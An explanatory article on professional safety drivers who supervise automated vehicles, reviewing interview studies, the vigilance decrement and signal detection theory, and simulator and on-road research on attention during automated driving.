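# How well professional test drivers monitor automated vehicles and take over from them

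## What does a test driver have to do?

A test driver is trained and paid to sit in the driver's seat of an automated vehicle still under development, watch the software drive, and take control when it makes a mistake. Companies also use the titles "safety driver" and "safety operator". Developers need them because a system that does well in simulation and on a closed track must still be tested in ordinary traffic, where nobody can predict all its mistakes.

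Uber and the British developer Wayve opened a robotaxi service in London on 3 September 2026, with human safety drivers in its 15 vehicles (Bangor University, *Human safety drivers in Uber robotaxis could lose skills*). Nuro, a Californian company, ran its robotaxis around the clock in the San Francisco Bay Area and Houston from December 2025, always with someone in the driver's seat. In November 2026 it began testing on public roads with nobody behind the wheel (Faisal, 2026, *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*). Test drivers thus tend to be employed during the period when a system's mistakes go from frequent to rare.

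Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 test drivers for *Work with AI and Work for AI*. Companies recruit experienced drivers for this work and send them into risky traffic with imperfect vehicles. The interviews showed that the drivers learned to cope with defective algorithms and adjusted their view of the machine as they worked. Richman (2026) reports in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres have injured test drivers at the American robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox, sometimes keeping them off work for months.

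### A day in the seat

Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024), in *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, interviewed all six test drivers of an automated minibus in Oxfordshire and their trainer. The six were bus drivers with 4 to 16 years' experience. A shift ran from 07:00 to 18:30 with two half-hour breaks, usually on two days a week. Two drivers shared the bus and swapped seats every hour or two. For five weeks they circled a business park at up to 20 mph, then for seven weeks ran a longer route to a railway station, with a stretch at 40 mph.

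The drivers had to take over less often on the second route than on the first. On the first, three drivers recalled needing to take over two to four times in a run of about 12 minutes, not counting roadworks, or once every three to six minutes. On the second, one driver recalled needing to do so "maybe once or twice" in a round trip of about 40 minutes, or once every 20 to 40 minutes. By that driver's account, the time between necessary takeovers had grown several times longer within a few months. These counts are a poor measure of software errors, because they rely on memory and the drivers also took over to spare passengers a hard stop or to avoid holding up traffic.

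AVSC (2019), a voluntary industry code for developers from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, gives the test driver two duties: to anticipate a failure and to control the vehicle during one. The driver also has smaller tasks, such as attending briefings on software changes before a trip and reporting odd behaviour afterwards. Anticipation is the harder duty to define, because drivers usually cannot predict when they will have to take over (*Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, 2023). But they can learn how the system tends to behave. One Oxfordshire driver knew that the bus braked harshly near an old power station entrance, and often took the controls just before it got there. A trainer quoted in *Change as an Opportunity*, an account of the job by the German mobility company MOIA, likewise tells recruits that they must understand how the vehicle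 reacts as well as read the road.

### How the job differs from using an automated car

Much of the research is about two kinds of consumer who, like test drivers, sit behind the wheel while software drives. The usual terms come from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which grades driving automation from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (the software can drive everywhere without a human).

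The driver of a Level 2 (assisted) car has to watch at all times. SAE's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020) describes this driver as doing part of the driving and supervising the rest in real time. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a current example, steers, brakes and changes lanes but needs ongoing human supervision. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) includes 17 interviews with its users.

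The user of a conditionally automated (Level 3) car may look away from the road until the car issues a takeover request, an alert to resume control. SAE calls this person the "fallback-ready user", and AVSC distinguishes that role from the test driver's.

A test driver usually supervises a Level 4 prototype. The finished product should need no human within a defined set of roads and conditions, but the prototype still does. The test driver must therefore watch constantly, like the driver of an assisted car, but has idle hands, like the user of conditional automation. This combination makes the research hard to apply. An experiment in which volunteers read a magazine until an alarm sounds measures how people return to a task they were allowed to leave, and a test driver is never allowed to leave it. Tesla owners have more similar duties, but they aren't selected, trained or paid to perform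 them.

### One intervention, step by step

Suppose the bus begins to drift towards the centre line while a lorry approaches. The driver has to see the drift, judge that the bus will not correct it, decide to act, move hands and feet to the controls, and bring the bus back to a steady course. A takeover request shortens only some of these steps. In a silent failure, an error that comes with no alert, the driver has to do all of them without any prompt.

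| Step | With a takeover request | In a silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard or error appears | The system detects that it has reached a limit | The system detects nothing amiss |
| The driver sees it | A sound, light or vibration calls the driver back to the road | The driver must already be looking, and in the right place |
| The driver judges that the system will not cope | The alert largely settles the matter | The driver must tell an error from an odd but harmless manoeuvre |
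| The driver decides to act | The alert is an instruction to act | The driver weighs the danger against the cost of interrupting the test |
| Hands and feet move to the controls | No saving, unless the alert came early | No help |
| The driver stabilises the car | No saving, unless the alert came early | No help, and often less room |

Even after a good alert, the driver still has to work out what is going on. Calvert, Parkin and colleagues (2019), in *Potential challenges facing persons-in-charge of automated buses*, a review of earlier research, note that people can pay more attention to the alert than to the situation that triggered it. Frequent false alerts reduce trust in the system, and very rare ones can lead people to trust it too much. The review also distinguishes the time a person takes to re-engage with driving from the longer time they need to return to driving normally. Timing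 a driver only until they first touch the brake doesn't measure that longer period.

The Oxfordshire interviews are most revealing about how drivers judge whether to intervene. The trainer's rule was "if in doubt, take back control", and early on the drivers followed it freely. With experience they began to wait. One said that by the end of the first trial, if the bus veered off course, he gave it the benefit of the doubt until it started to cross the white line. Another advised against taking control too soon, and preferred to watch in the mirror how close to the kerb the bus would go. At 40 mph a vehicle covers about 18 metres every second, so waiting even a second to see whether the software will correct itself is risky. But there were also reasons to wait. The bus did correct itself most of the time, and a driver who took over at every wobble would teach the developer very little about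 it.

Drivers face some of the same tension when deciding whether to act. The trainer told Flower and colleagues that safety came first, but also that the team liked the bus to run in autonomous mode as much as possible. After a tense first few loops, he had encouraged the drivers to override it less often. Moving to the controls seems to have been easier than deciding to act. The drivers most often used the brake, none had trouble physically regaining control, and the trainer thought most people's natural reaction was correct. If that is right, most of the time at risk in a silent failure is in the steps before the driver moves.

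### Out of the loop

Someone who steers a car by hand constantly makes small corrections and sees their effects, which keeps them aware of speed, gaps and what other people are about to do. Someone who only watches gets less of this feedback. Researchers call the resulting loss of awareness and readiness the out-of-the-loop problem. According to Calvert and colleagues, it makes people respond late when automation fails, because they first have to work out the state of the system, the situation and what to do. One remedy in their review is to give people regular periods of manual control.

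Automation complacency means checking a system less because it has been reliable. It often occurs together with being out of the loop, but an attentive driver can still be out of the loop, and a driver who knows the road well may be complacent because he has stopped expecting trouble. On the second bus route, one driver watched the vehicle mount the kerb at a roundabout and thought that it should not be doing that, but did not take control at once because "it usually corrects itself". He may have been complacent, or his trust may have matched the bus's reliability. The bus had improved by then and all six drivers trusted it more, but interviews alone cannot show whether their trust had grown more than the improvement justified.

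### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants with examples from flight decks, makes the classic case against leaving people to watch machines. It describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, mainly monitoring the system and taking over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that people are badly placed to do either.

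She drew on laboratory studies of vigilance to claim that "even a highly motivated human being" cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Operators also will not check a system well after it has run acceptably for a long time. An automatic alarm can alert them to problems, but someone still has to notice when the alarm itself is not working. Noticing this is the test driver's job, since a takeover request is an alarm and a silent failure is one for which the alarm does not sound.

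She made two points about taking over. First, manual skill fades without use, so an expert operator who has spent months watching may no longer be expert, and will be called on just when conditions are abnormal and demand more skill than usual. Second, it takes time to learn the current state of the process. Plant operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their turn at the controls to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who must act quickly has to act on minimal information.

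The half-hour of preparation surely does not carry over to a road vehicle, since a driver can take in a street in seconds. Fading skill is less of a worry for someone who drives to work and drives the test vehicle by hand for part of the day, although the worry may grow as manual driving decreases. Watching traffic is also less monotonous than watching a control panel. The Oxfordshire drivers all said they were never bored, which they put down mainly to having to watch the lorries and pedestrians around them. But watching pedestrians is only part of monitoring the software, and a driver who is busy doing so can still miss a software error.

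However, Bainbridge argued that only a reliable automatic response can handle failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning. Many driving errors leave no more time than that. She thought "overlearned" manual responses could gain time in somewhat slower failures if they were practiced frequently, and braking is a highly overlearned response.

Her paper also implies that if high motivation cannot sustain monitoring, better pay and closer supervision probably won't either. Yet she ended her discussion of skills by suggesting that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in operator training. AVSC notes that test drivers must stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer. It recommends that developers select people who like new technology without being naively confident in it, and that trainers introduce deliberate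 faults on a closed course. For driving on the road, the code calls for regular breaks, a ban on personal phones and some form of driver monitoring. It also acknowledges that no definitive research exists on how long a test driver's shift should be.

It is therefore still unclear whether selection, training, pay and supervision change the result. The bus trial is mildly encouraging, because there were no safety incidents or near misses and no driver reported difficulty concentrating. But six volunteers who were proud of the work and keen to continue had reason to describe it favorably. The trial also lasted only twelve weeks, and Flower and colleagues had no measurements of reaction time or gaze to compare with the drivers' accounts.

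### Three reasons a driver may miss a failure

A driver may fail to respond because they have become less vigilant, are sleepy, or have chosen to do something else. Accounts of test driving often group these causes under "inattention", but they require different remedies.

Vigilance declines with time on task. A driver can be awake, sober and facing the road and still detect rare events less often or more slowly than at the start; psychologists disagree about why. Sleepiness depends on how long and how recently a person has slept and on the time of day, so a driver can be sleepy from the first minute of a night shift, and swapping seats every hour will not fix that. Passive fatigue makes the two harder to tell apart, because monotony can tire a well-rested person. Calvert and colleagues summarise research by Saxby and colleagues in which passive fatigue impaired braking and steering in an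 emergency, but fatigue from continuous active driving did not.

Drivers can choose to do something distracting, such as picking up a phone, at any point in a shift. This kind of distraction was at issue in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. Boredom or trust in the system may make distraction more tempting, but because it is still a choice, rules, cameras and the prospect of dismissal can plausibly influence it. They have much less effect on a driver who is trying to pay attention and failing. AVSC recommends monitoring whether drivers are alert, where their eyes and head are pointed, and whether their hands are near the wheel. This should catch a phone in the lap and may catch drooping eyelids, but it can miss a driver whose vigilance has declined while their head, eyes and hands are still correctly positioned.

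## What is the vigilance decrement and what causes it?

During the Second World War, British aircrew flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for blips from German submarines. The operators had extensive training and every reason to do well, but they missed more blips the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Research Council.

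Mackworth built a simulated radar task, the Clock Test, and published the results in 1948. A clock hand jumped forward one second at a time. Occasionally it jumped two seconds, and the person watching had to press a button. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, double jumps came about 12 times per half-hour and a session usually lasted two hours. Roughly one jump in 150 was therefore a double jump.

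Detection accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the field, includes redrawn curves from three other laboratories that found the same pattern at different levels. In one, people detected about 85% of signals at the start and 75% at the end. In the other two, they started at around 70% and finished slightly above 50%. Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance, but not by urging people to pay attention.

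Teichner pooled studies of simple visual signals in *Predicting Human Performance III* and described the vigilance decrement as rapid, small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. At least half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes, and in very demanding tasks it can begin within the first few. The Oxfordshire bus drivers swapped seats every hour or two, by which time most of the decrement would have occurred in a typical laboratory observer. However, this pattern is an average. Parasuraman and Jiang pointed out in 2012 that individuals rarely follow it closely, so a company cannot use it to predict when a particular driver will start to miss things.

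The vigilance decrement can also occur when signals are more frequent than Mackworth's. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, a conference study, 56 people watched a stream of images and responded to any that stayed on screen for 1.2 seconds instead of 0.8. Their detection rate fell over time whether these targets made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the images.

### Failing to see and declining to respond

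Someone who presses the button less often may have become worse at seeing the double jump, or may still see something odd but have become less willing to report it. A count of missed signals cannot separate these possibilities, a point Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) still needed to make in *Beyond detection rate*. Researchers can separate them with signal detection theory, which also takes into account false alarms, or reports of a signal when there was none. Klein and Feltmate describe the British psychologist Donald Broadbent explaining the idea at a 1961 symposium, when most vigilance researchers paid little attention to false alarms.

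Suppose a test driver keeps judging how wrong the vehicle's behaviour looks. Normal driving sometimes looks a little wrong and real errors sometimes look almost normal, so the two sets of impressions overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two sets, in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is how wrong things must look before the driver acts, measured from the midpoint between the averages. Both come from the hit rate (the share of real signals that the person reports) and the false-alarm rate (the share of non-signals that the person reports as signals):

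d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A positive c means that the person leans towards not responding. The figures in this table are invented:

| Observer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the watch | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
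| Later, having become more cautious | 75% | 2% | 2.73 | 0.69 |
| Later, unchanged but tuned out one-sixth of the time | 75% | 4.2% | 2.41 | 0.53 |

An observer who has become more cautious during a task misses far more signals than at the start, but is barely worse at telling signals from non-signals. The main change is that they want more evidence before they respond.

The observer who tunes out for one-sixth of the time has the same sensitivity and criterion as before whenever they are paying attention. Because they respond to nothing during the lapses, the formulas give a lower d′ (sensitivity) and a higher c (criterion). Klein and Feltmate warn that such lapses are difficult to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lost sensitivity.

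A test driver with poor sensitivity does not recognise that the bus is drifting, while one with a strict criterion sees the drift but waits for more evidence, like the driver in Oxfordshire who gave the bus the benefit of the doubt. Because a drift grows, a driver who waits usually does act, but late. Practice at spotting errors would not help such a driver much, but a firm rule to take over when in doubt might.

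Some caution is reasonable when signals are rare. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, an observer should respond once the evidence is β times as likely to come from a signal as from a non-signal, where

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

and p is the proportion of events that are signals. Say, purely for illustration, that one moment in 1,000 contains a real error. If misses and false alarms cost the same, β is 999 and the driver should wait for overwhelming evidence. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a needless takeover, β drops to about 1, and the driver should act as soon as the scene fits an error as well as it fits normal driving. A driver who has adjusted to how seldom the software fails, but not to what a failure could cost, will wait too long.

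People seem to adjust to how rare signals are. Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for the idea that observers expect too many signals at first, then cut back until they report about as many as actually occur. If test drivers behave the same way, they will become more reluctant to intervene as the software improves, even if each remaining error is just as dangerous. Expectations can also persist after conditions change. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people trained with frequent signals did better in later tests than people trained with rare ones, however common the signals were in the test.

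### Does sensitivity fall as well?

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether people watching for signals become less able to detect them over time or only more reluctant to report them. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found only greater reluctance, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a fall in d′, a measure of the ability to detect signals, when people watched a moving clock hand for brief pauses.

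By 1979 Raja Parasuraman thought that sensitivity (d′) fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a standard held in memory (a "successive" task) rather than with something present at the same time (a "simultaneous" task). In one experiment, people listened for 45 minutes either for a tone hidden in a burst of noise or for a tone slightly louder than the usual one, with sounds coming 15 or 30 times a minute. Hits and false alarms declined in all four versions, but d′ fell only when people listened for the louder tone at the faster rate.

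See and colleagues (1995) checked this against a much larger body of work, covering 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies of adults published between 1980 and 1992. For each condition, they divided the drop in sensitivity from the first period of the watch to the last by the square root of the mean square error, a measure of how much the scores varied for other reasons. The effect averaged 0.73, with a median of 0.55, and sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions. They concluded that observers lose some ability to discriminate in many more tasks than Parasuraman had identified.

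How much they lose depends on the kind of task and the pace of events:

- When people compared physical qualities such as brightness with a remembered standard, the predicted effect rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at 60 events a minute.
- When they judged symbols such as digits with everything they needed in view, it rose from near zero to about 0.5.
- In the other two combinations (physical qualities in view, and symbols compared from memory), a faster pace slightly reduced the predicted effect.

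Driving is hard to place in this scheme. A driver who compares the bus's position with a painted line can see both, but one who senses that the bus is braking later than usual relies on memory. Traffic also doesn't arrive in separate, countable events.

There is also a serious problem with how sensitivity is measured. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that modern vigilance tasks are often so short or so easy that people make almost no false alarms from the start. When people then become more cautious, their hits fall but their false alarms can barely fall further, so calculated sensitivity drops even if their ability to detect signals has not changed.

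For example, suppose another invented observer grows more cautious while their true d′ stays at 3.5. Their hit rate falls from 82% to 66% and their false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.1%. A short session contains too few events to tell 0.5% from 0.1%. If the researcher uses 0.5% as the false-alarm rate both times, d′ appears to drop from 3.5 to 3.0.

Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by asking people to respond to words for four-legged animals. One group also saw occasional lures, words for animals without four legs, which caused more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to decline across all the words. When the researchers compared only responses to targets and lures, the decline disappeared, but participants' criterion for responding still became stricter. In 2021, Luna and colleagues similarly found an apparent loss of sensitivity only in participants whose false-alarm rate was already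 close to zero.

Fraulini and colleagues published a critique of the 2016 paper a year later. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that the paper leaves out much of the older literature, and they think it is unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss entirely. But they want work like See's meta-analysis redone with methods that rule out the artefact. Until then, 0.73 is best read as an upper estimate, since an unknown part of it may reflect caution rather than lost sensitivity.

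### Lapses

In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) separated caution, lost sensitivity and lapses by varying the strength of the signal. They plotted how often people reported a signal against how strong it was, which normally gives an S-shaped curve. Someone who becomes more cautious needs a stronger signal, so the whole curve shifts sideways. Someone who loses sensitivity confuses weak signals with noise more often, so the curve becomes less steep. Someone whose attention lapses sometimes misses even unmistakable signals, so the top of the curve levels off below 100%.

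In *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani compared how a convenience sample of 99 young adults performed in the first and last four minutes of the task. They found evidence for all three changes.

Later studies have backed two of them, greater caution and more lapses. Gyles and colleagues (*A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*) repeated the experiment online with 129 people and found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of greater caution, but only weak evidence of lost sensitivity. In a preregistered replication, with the analysis fixed in advance, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*) attributed most of the decrement to caution and lapses. Román-Caballero and colleagues (*Changes in Response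 Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance*) reached the same conclusion by applying the method to existing data from 553 people on a different task. In May 2026, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (*Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*) again found greater caution without a loss of sensitivity.

Loss of sensitivity is therefore the least well-established part of the decrement, at least in simple displays watched by young adults and online volunteers. Lapses of attention are probably the most dangerous part for a test driver. When a vehicle heads into the wrong lane, even a driver who is very cautious about intervening soon has enough evidence to act, but a driver cannot use that evidence during a lapse.

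### Why does it happen?

None of these measurements explains why people become cautious or lapse. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory can explain it and think that several causes often operate together, but the main theories suggest different remedies.

The traditional **low-arousal** view is that a dull task lowers observers' arousal until they are too drowsy to notice things. Consistent with this, nicotine, amphetamine and caffeine reversed the decline in rats, and caffeine reduced it in jumping spiders, which show a decrement much like that of humans. But a stimulant might help a tired observer whatever caused the decline. On this view, a busier display should help too, but the decline usually gets steeper when events come faster. Grier and colleagues (2003) add that people do not find vigilance tasks restful and give them high scores on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire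 about perceived workload.

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in 2008 that watching uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the brain can restore it. This depletion would explain the high workload, and why the decrement is worse when events come quickly or the task loads memory. It also fits experiments in which people performed worse when events came at irregular intervals, which kept them from resting briefly between events.

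Some harder tasks, however, produce less decline. Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours and found little or no decrement, although the observers missed many signals throughout. Ariga and Lleras found in 2011 that performance declined less in people who occasionally had to switch to a second task than in people who only kept watch.

Defenders of depletion theory reply that what runs low is a specific capacity for executive processing, not general willpower. But nobody has a direct measure of how much is left, so the theory is hard to use for predicting results, though it can easily explain them afterwards. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls depletion theory the most popular account, but "at best a qualitative and vague model".

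**Mindlessness.** Robertson, Manly and colleagues proposed in the late 1990s that repetition leads people to respond automatically. Their test shows a stream of digits, and the participant presses a key for every digit except one, such as 3. People who pressed by mistake more often also reported more slips of attention in daily life, and patients with more severe brain injuries made more errors. If the theory is right, a more varied task should keep people engaged, and several experiments support that. Grier and colleagues' workload scores are hard to reconcile with the theory, because someone responding automatically should not find the work taxing. The errors may also come from simply going too fast. Bedi and colleagues concluded in 2024 that they were associated with a bias towards responding, and that the digits are too easy to tell apart for a good test of vigilance.

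**Failing control.** Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015) tried to reconcile these findings. They suggested that the supply of attention stays constant but the mind drifts towards its own thoughts by default. In their theory, keeping attention on the task requires executive control, which weakens with time, so more attention goes to those thoughts. Executive control should therefore decline along with vigilance during a watch. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (Luna, Tortajada and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a task that measures both. People judged the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows beside it, and also watched for times when the central arrow was out of line. Both abilities declined, but the correlation between the two declines was fairly small. Another group had found no decline in executive control over time. The theory also doesn't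 explain why control would weaken if the supply of attention stays constant.

In 2013, Kurzban and colleagues proposed an explanation based on **opportunity cost**. In their account, the brain continually compares the value of carrying on with the value of whatever else it could be doing, though not necessarily consciously. When a long watch yields nothing, the alternatives look better and attention moves to them. If so, employers should be able to keep people watching by making the task more rewarding. But when Reteig and colleagues introduced rewards during a watch in 2019, performance improved only briefly. The wartime radar operators also missed submarines, despite having a very strong reason to watch. A supporter of the theory could reply that the operators' alternatives had become more attractive too. Unless researchers measure the value of those alternatives beforehand, the theory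 can explain almost any result.

Drivers may differ from laboratory observers in their workload. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of studies of partly automated driving, reports that people who have just supervised such a car often rate the work as less demanding than driving by hand. McWilliams and Ward attribute these drivers' decline in vigilance to having too little to do, which brings on passive fatigue or lets the mind wander. If test drivers are like them, a lighter workload would worsen the decline and an additional task might reduce it. But the Oxfordshire drivers reported no boredom in traffic, so underload may be a bigger problem on an empty motorway than in a busy town.

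## Does attention decline over hours of supervising automated driving?

People supervising a simulated automated car get worse at spotting hazards within 40 minutes. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), 22 young adults monitored a simulated car as it drove itself past vehicles stopped at junctions. Some of these vehicles were in dangerous positions that the automation could not detect, and the drivers pressed a button on the steering wheel whenever they saw one. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. They also tended to react more slowly, and found the monitoring difficult and stressful.

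The same team then tried to find out why. A more demanding task should keep drivers alert if they miss hazards because they have too little to do and grow complacent, but it should make them worse if monitoring overloads them. Sixty students, aged about 20 on average, each supervised a car travelling at 60 mph on a straight road in fog. Stopped vehicles came into view every two seconds for half the students and every four seconds for the rest, and stayed visible for about a third of a second. About 5% of the vehicles were hazards, which stuck out 38 cm into the lane. The vehicles alternated between left and right for some students and appeared on a random side for others.

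Rice University (2019) reported that students' accuracy in detecting hazards fell by 7% to 21% over 40 minutes, and that even in the first ten minutes it was at best close to 88%. In KTTZ's radio report *Studying the Safety of Self-Driving Cars*, Newton attributed the decline to the high demands on attention. Students also detected fewer hazards when the vehicles came faster or from an unpredictable side.

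Overload theory predicts a steeper decline when the task is harder. Accuracy did fall most in the hardest version and least in the easiest, but with only 15 students in each version these differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't quite confirm the prediction. It did show that people monitor less accurately when monitoring is harder.

It also couldn't test complacency, where drivers check a reliable system less, because this car missed a hazard every 38 or 75 seconds on average, depending on the version. A test driver whose vehicle goes half an hour without a mistake has much more reason to relax. Mishler and Chen (2023), in *Boring But Demanding*, found evidence that drivers' attention was depleted and that they disengaged from the task, so overload and boredom may both contribute to declining attention.

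In the 60-student experiment, sensitivity fell and the response criterion became stricter, meaning students became less willing to report a hazard. The practice drive may explain some of the change in criterion. In that drive, 10% of vehicles were dangerous, so students may have started out expecting too many hazards and then adjusted. This would fit the timing, as most of the fall in detections came between the first and second ten minutes. Such an adjustment should not reduce sensitivity, but about 11% of the false-alarm scores were already zero, and measured sensitivity can drop artificially when false alarms cannot fall any further.

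Greenlee's team later compared automated with manual driving in another 40-minute hazard task with 26 people. Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, report that performance held steady in manual driving. Under automation, people made more false alarms over time and became worse at telling hazards from harmless vehicles. The comparison suggests that 40 minutes in a simulator isn't enough by itself to cause the decline. However, false alarms rose in this experiment, fell in the 60-student one and stayed level in the first, so it is still unclear how drivers' judgement changes.

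Greenlee told KTTZ that detection dropped by 10% to 40% across this line of research. Test drivers probably miss a smaller share of serious errors than the students did. A real vehicle drifting out of its lane stays in view and the error grows, so a driver whose attention lapses briefly usually has another chance to notice it, though with less room to act. But the students had far more hazards to keep them occupied than a test driver has when the automation is working well.

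### Measuring attention on real roads

Researchers can't safely stage hazards like these on a public motorway, so many on-road studies use the detection response task. A small motor on the driver's arm vibrates every three to five seconds, and the driver presses a switch attached to one finger as quickly as possible. The equipment records how long each response takes and how many vibrations the driver misses. The task measures spare attention, because a driver absorbed in something else should respond late or not at all.

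In *Driver's Arousal and Workload Under Partial Vehicle Automation*, a University of Utah study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2020) tested 71 people aged 21 to 64 in up to four Level 2 cars: a Cadillac, a Nissan, a Tesla and a Volvo. Drivers had to respond to vibrations during drives of about 20 minutes, with the assistance on or off. They responded to 96% of vibrations when driving manually and 95% when assisted, and were slightly slower when assisted. Whether the assistance was on explained at most 2.7% of the variation in any measure.

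Strayer and colleagues concluded that drivers paid slightly more attention to the road with the assistance on. The drivers' slower responses to vibrations fit this conclusion, because a driver who is busy checking the car has less attention left for vibrations. Drivers also said they felt more nervous and excited, which supported the conclusion, as did their reduced alpha activity, a brain rhythm that increases with fatigue and visual disengagement.

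A drowsy driver also responds slowly, and Strayer and colleagues acknowledge that the task cannot distinguish too much arousal from too little. *80 MPH and out-of-the-loop* (Biondi, Lohani and colleagues, 2018), an earlier Utah experiment with a Tesla, also found worse detection during assisted driving. Biondi and colleagues took this as a sign of lower workload, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), a review that pooled 41 studies. Researchers therefore need other evidence to interpret a slow response.

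The 2020 result is encouraging, but it comes from 20-minute drives, and most of the drivers had never used the technology. A researcher sat beside them, and even a silent passenger may help keep a driver alert. The drivers could not use a phone or play music, and the vibrations may have kept them awake. Strayer and colleagues also did not compare the beginning of a drive with its end.

The task is a poor measure of where a driver is looking, because someone glancing at the touchscreen can feel and respond to every vibration and still miss a braking car. In *Human Factors Assessment of On-Road L2 Driving*, Biondi and Jajo had 30 people drive a Tesla on an Ontario highway for about 40 minutes with its assistance on and about 40 minutes with it off. Average response times were almost identical, at 541 milliseconds with assistance and 551 without, but the drivers looked away from the road for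 about 8% of the assisted drive, compared with 4% of the manual one.

Drivers may also shift their attention elsewhere in the scene. Eddine and colleagues gave 27 people two simulated drives of about ten minutes each, then a surprise test on the billboards they had passed. When the automation was driving, people were more likely to look at the billboards and to recognise them afterwards. They were awake and noticing their surroundings, but some of what they noticed was useless for supervising the car.

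### Do drivers get slower as a drive goes on?

Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, divided driving into eight consecutive periods and found that responses slowed more over time with assistance on than off. Average response times across all the periods did not differ between assisted and manual driving, so reporting only averages could hide this kind of decline. Drivers responded most slowly in the Volvo, and the researchers attributed the differences between cars to their displays and controls.

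This is the best on-road evidence here of a vigilance decrement during assisted driving, but it probably doesn't describe hours of unbroken supervision. Vasta and Biondi list the study as 160 minutes of driving, but its data probably come from the same drives as the 2020 study, because its 71 participants and four cars match. In the 2020 study, people drove for about 20 minutes at a time, with breaks in between.

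Vasta and Biondi describe another experiment by McDonnell's team that found the opposite. Thirty people drove on the road for 72 minutes. They responded more slowly in assisted mode overall, but got faster as the assisted drive went on, perhaps because they were still getting used to the car. On-road experiments so far have not consistently found that responses slow with time.

Simulator studies make it easier to compare short and long periods. The review includes four that did so, by Saxby, Zhang, Zhao, and Miller and Boyle.

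| Experiment | People | Length | Difference between short and long driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxby and colleagues, 2013 | 72, in three groups | 10, 30 or 50 minutes | Drivers rated automation as less work than manual driving only after 50 minutes |
| Miller and Boyle, 2019 | 48 | 40 minutes on each of three days | Glances away from the road were longer late in the assisted drive than early on, but not in the manual drive |
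| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | 48 | 60 minutes | After 40 minutes, assisted drivers responded more slowly than manual drivers and had more alpha activity |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2022 | 58 | 60 minutes | Assisted drivers responded faster than manual drivers in the first 10 minutes only |

In all four studies, the effect of automation depended on how long people had been driving. A ten-minute test would have missed the slower responses that Zhang's team found after 40 minutes, and in Zhao's experiment it would have made assistance look helpful. A short demonstration run could likewise mislead a developer who uses it to check a new test driver's alertness.

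### Passive fatigue and sleepiness

The later changes look more like passive fatigue, or tiredness from monotony, than the rapid decline Mackworth found. Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues note in *It's Out of Our Hands Now!* that active fatigue comes from sustained effort and is the usual kind in manual driving. *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, from the Technical University of Munich, argues that passive fatigue can reduce vigilance without the overload that Greenlee's team proposed as a cause.

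In *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue*, Coyne, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured how tired people became in a simulator. Participants drove manually, used automation while doing a memory task, and spent 50 minutes in automated driving with nothing else to do. They were significantly more fatigued after the 50 minutes than in the other two conditions. About 80% had signs of sleepiness, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake. Their heart rates fell and they blinked more.

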